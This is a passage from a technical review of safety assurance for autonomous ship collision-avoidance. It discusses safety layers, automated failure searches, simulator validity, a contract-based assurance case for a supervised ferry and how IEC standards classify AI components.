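A safety layer can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The developer would need 300,000 encounters without a collision to show directly that the complete system collides in fewer than one encounter in 100,000. Testing the two parts separately might take only 300 encounters in which the policy proposes nothing unsafe, plus 3,000 unsafe proposals that the layer corrects every time. The first test supports a rate of unsafe proposals below one in 100 encounters, and the second supports a rate of failed corrections below one in 1,000 unsafe proposals.

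This is probably the best practical argument for a safety layer, but it relies on test evidence about the network. Krasowski and Althoff's policies with the rule reward would not qualify, because they collided in 2.85 per cent of encounters without the shield. Multiplying the two rates also requires the failures to be independent. If each rate is known with 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence in both is only 90 per cent.

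### Searching for failures automatically

Random encounters are an inefficient way to find dangerous behaviour, because ships pass safely in most of them. Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2023) developed a more selective method in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*. They write each requirement in signal temporal logic so that a program can give every simulated encounter a robustness score, as in the later work by Müller and colleagues.

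A Gaussian process then estimates the scores of untested encounters and the uncertainty of each estimate. The software uses these estimates to choose the next test, favouring encounters where the score is probably low or very uncertain. Suppose the ship exceeds its required distance from another ship by 200 metres when the other ship moves at 5 metres per second, but by only 40 metres when the other ship moves at 7 metres per second. The next test might use 8 metres per second.

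The method can find failures with far fewer simulations than random testing, and the uncertainty estimates show which encounters still need tests. But a Gaussian process normally assumes that similar encounters have similar scores. A neural network may turn the ship to starboard in one encounter and to port in an almost identical one, so a narrow region of failures could lie between two tests that both went well.

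Later methods search with reinforcement learning. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), a network is trained to make the ship under test collide by controlling two other ships. It can choose up to five waypoints for each of them, and they can turn by at most 30 degrees at a time. The reward favours smooth paths that lead to an interception. The tester does not need the collision-avoidance software's code, so the method would suit an assessor whose supplier wants to keep that code secret.

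After training, the tester caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases. The other ships were steered to hit the ship under test, so this figure does not estimate the collision rate at sea. The system under test also had a known weakness, since it dealt with several threats one at a time. The researchers trained and scored the tester on the same 100 cases, so the result does not show how well the tester would do in new traffic.

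Sitorus and colleagues then changed the ship's avoiding turn from starboard to port. The same tester caused collisions in only 19 cases, but after the tester was trained further against both versions, it caused 55. The ship had seemed much safer mainly because the tester had learned to attack a ship that turned the other way. An old tester may therefore give false reassurance when a developer changes the policy or its safety layer, and the search has to start again.

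Different search methods also find different failures. In one case, an algorithm that tried sharper manoeuvres found a collision that two others had missed. In two other cases, none of the three found a collision, because the other ships could not reach the own ship in time. When a test finds no collision, an assessor therefore needs to know whether the system is safe, the search method was too weak to find one, or a collision was impossible from the start.

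Developers need a search to find ways the system can fail and a random sample of encounters to estimate how often it does. They should not include encounters chosen by the search in an estimate of the collision rate.

### When a simulated encounter counts as evidence

A simulator can run 30,000 encounters in days, while a ferry with 20 encounters a day would need about four years. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* concludes that real-life testing alone cannot support safe deployment. But the confidence limits calculated above apply to the simulated world, and more runs don't correct the simulator's errors.

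Suppose one real encounter in 1,000 involves a small boat that the radar cannot see, and the ship hits one in ten of these boats. The real collision rate is then at least one in 10,000 encounters. If the simulator gives the ship a perfect list of nearby boats, these collisions will not occur in simulation, whether there are 30,000 runs or 30 million.

*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification Principles* (Glomsrud, Kemna et al., 2024) sets three conditions for using simulations as evidence. The tests must cover enough of the system's possible behaviour, the results must be measurable against the acceptance criteria, and the simulator must represent the component's surroundings well enough. For a navigation policy, those surroundings include the tracker, so the simulated tracker should make errors at least as large and as frequent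 as the real one's.

Engineers can check a simulator by running the same encounter on the water and comparing the tracks. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a simulator and a model basin that share hardware and software. Researchers have used the basin to test automatic docking with a model vessel, and the simulator to test a monitor for navigation rules. Basin tests can reveal errors in the simulator's ship model fairly cheaply, but they can't show how radar performs in heavy rain or how local crews behave.

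Full-scale trials are too few to measure a low collision rate. Sixty trials without a failure are evidence only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. Full-scale trials are more useful for checking the simulator, especially if engineers predict each result in advance and choose some encounters near the system's limits.

### An assurance case for a supervised ferry

An assurance case combines this evidence for one stated use. Glomsrud and colleagues, from DNV, the ferry-autonomy company Zeabuz and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, developed part of one for a ferry that follows a preset path and avoids collisions by changing speed. They gave each component a contract listing its guarantees and assumptions.

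Under its contract, the motion planner guarantees a next target position and speed that will keep the ferry safe, provided that someone has entered a valid route and safety distance, the planner receives accurate data about obstacles and the ferry, and the positioning system carries out the planner's orders accurately. The researchers found these assumptions by asking how the planner's orders could cause a collision, for example if an order were missing or specified the wrong speed. The contracts do not yet state how accurate the data must be, and the paper reports no test results.

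Suppose a learned policy chooses the ferry's speed while an operator on board watches. A safety filter allows a speed only if the ferry can stop before it reaches water that another boat could enter while it is stopping. At 2.5 metres per second, slowing by 0.1 metres per second every second, the ferry stops in 25 seconds and about 31 metres. A boat with a top speed of 5 metres per second can cover 125 metres in that time. In the shield's emergency test, a large ship could end up 729 metres from its predicted position. Worst-case prediction is therefore much more practical for this ferry than for a container ship.

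The main claim needs careful wording. Glomsrud and colleagues' ferry guarantees a minimum distance from obstacles, but a ferry that can only change speed cannot keep its distance from a boat that steers straight at it. A more defensible claim is that the ferry will not run into another boat, provided that the following supporting claims are true:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
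| The filter allows only speeds from which the ferry can stop in time | Proof, code review and tests with deliberately bad commands | Boats that exceed the assumed top speed |
| The tracker finds every relevant boat and measures its position accurately enough | Trials with small boats and kayaks in rain, darkness and waves | Swimmers and other objects that are rare or hard to detect |
| The ferry stops as the model predicts | Full-scale stopping tests with a full load, in the strongest approved wind and current | Thruster failures during a stop |
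| The policy seldom needs correction and completes its crossings | Random simulations, automated searches, and tests with the filter off | Traffic that differs from the simulations |
| The ferry and operator recognise when conditions are outside the approved limits | Tests of the monitor with false, late and missing data | Gradual changes that no sensor reports |
| The operator can take over in time | Drills at unexpected moments during normal shifts | Loss of attention over months of quiet service |

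Glomsrud and colleagues distinguish three types of evidence: observations of how a component behaves, insight into how it works, and circumstantial evidence about the developer's competence. Insight can provide much of the evidence for the filter, because engineers can read its formulas, but nearly all the evidence for the network has to come from observation. The developer would have to show how often the network's proposals are unsafe and identify exactly which version was tested, but would not have to explain the network's individual weights.

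A cautious filter might also keep the ferry at the quay on a busy summer day, when some boat is nearly always within range. The safety claim would still be true, but the ferry would be of little use. Assuming a lower top speed for other boats would allow more crossings but weaken the safety claim, so the operator and the approval body should agree on that speed before testing begins.

The handover that Murray and colleagues propose suits this ferry better than most ships, because the operator is on board and the ferry can usually hold its position while the operator works out what is happening. But the ferry should not wait in another vessel's path, so the filter also needs a rule for when to keep moving.

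### Where existing assurance methods fall short

*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025), a paper for a Royal Institution of Naval Architects conference, explains that existing methods do not fit autonomous ships well because they either assume that a system is deterministic and repeatable or rely heavily on human operators to reduce risk. The repeatability objection is weaker for a policy that does not change in service.

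Specification is a harder problem. IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, works best when engineers can state in advance exactly what the software should do, but nobody can list the right speed for every pattern of traffic. For a network that recognises objects, Barker and colleagues suggest specifying the training data instead, including the object types, the weather and the labelling rules. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no labelled examples, so its developer would have to specify the simulated encounters and the reward function.

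Barker and colleagues also use a classification from IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in 2024. Existing standards are enough for Class 1 systems. Class 2 systems need additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk of Class 3 systems sufficiently. A reinforcement-learning controller that works alone and keeps learning in service is in Class 3. Barker and colleagues advise against using such a system by itself in a safety-related function. They suggest moving it to a lower class by restricting where it operates, having simpler systems check its decisions and adding fallbacks.

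The ferry has all three protections and its policy does not learn in service, so it would probably be in Class 2. Barker and colleagues assign that class to a fixed object-recognition network that has radar as a backup. Class 2 still requires additional evidence about the AI component, so a safety layer makes the network easier to approve but does not exempt it from this requirement. Barker and colleagues are safety consultants, and their collision-avoidance example is hypothetical, so it does not show how an approval body would apply the classes.

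They recommend starting with a low level of autonomy and narrow operating limits, then raising the autonomy and widening the limits as evidence accumulates. The ferry might begin in daylight and light traffic. With 40 crossings a day and one encounter per crossing, it would have about 14,000 encounters in 350 days. If none led to a collision, the developer could claim a collision rate below about one in 4,700 encounters for the ferry with its operator. To support a later application to remove the operator, the developer would have to count every takeover that might have prevented a collision as a software failure.
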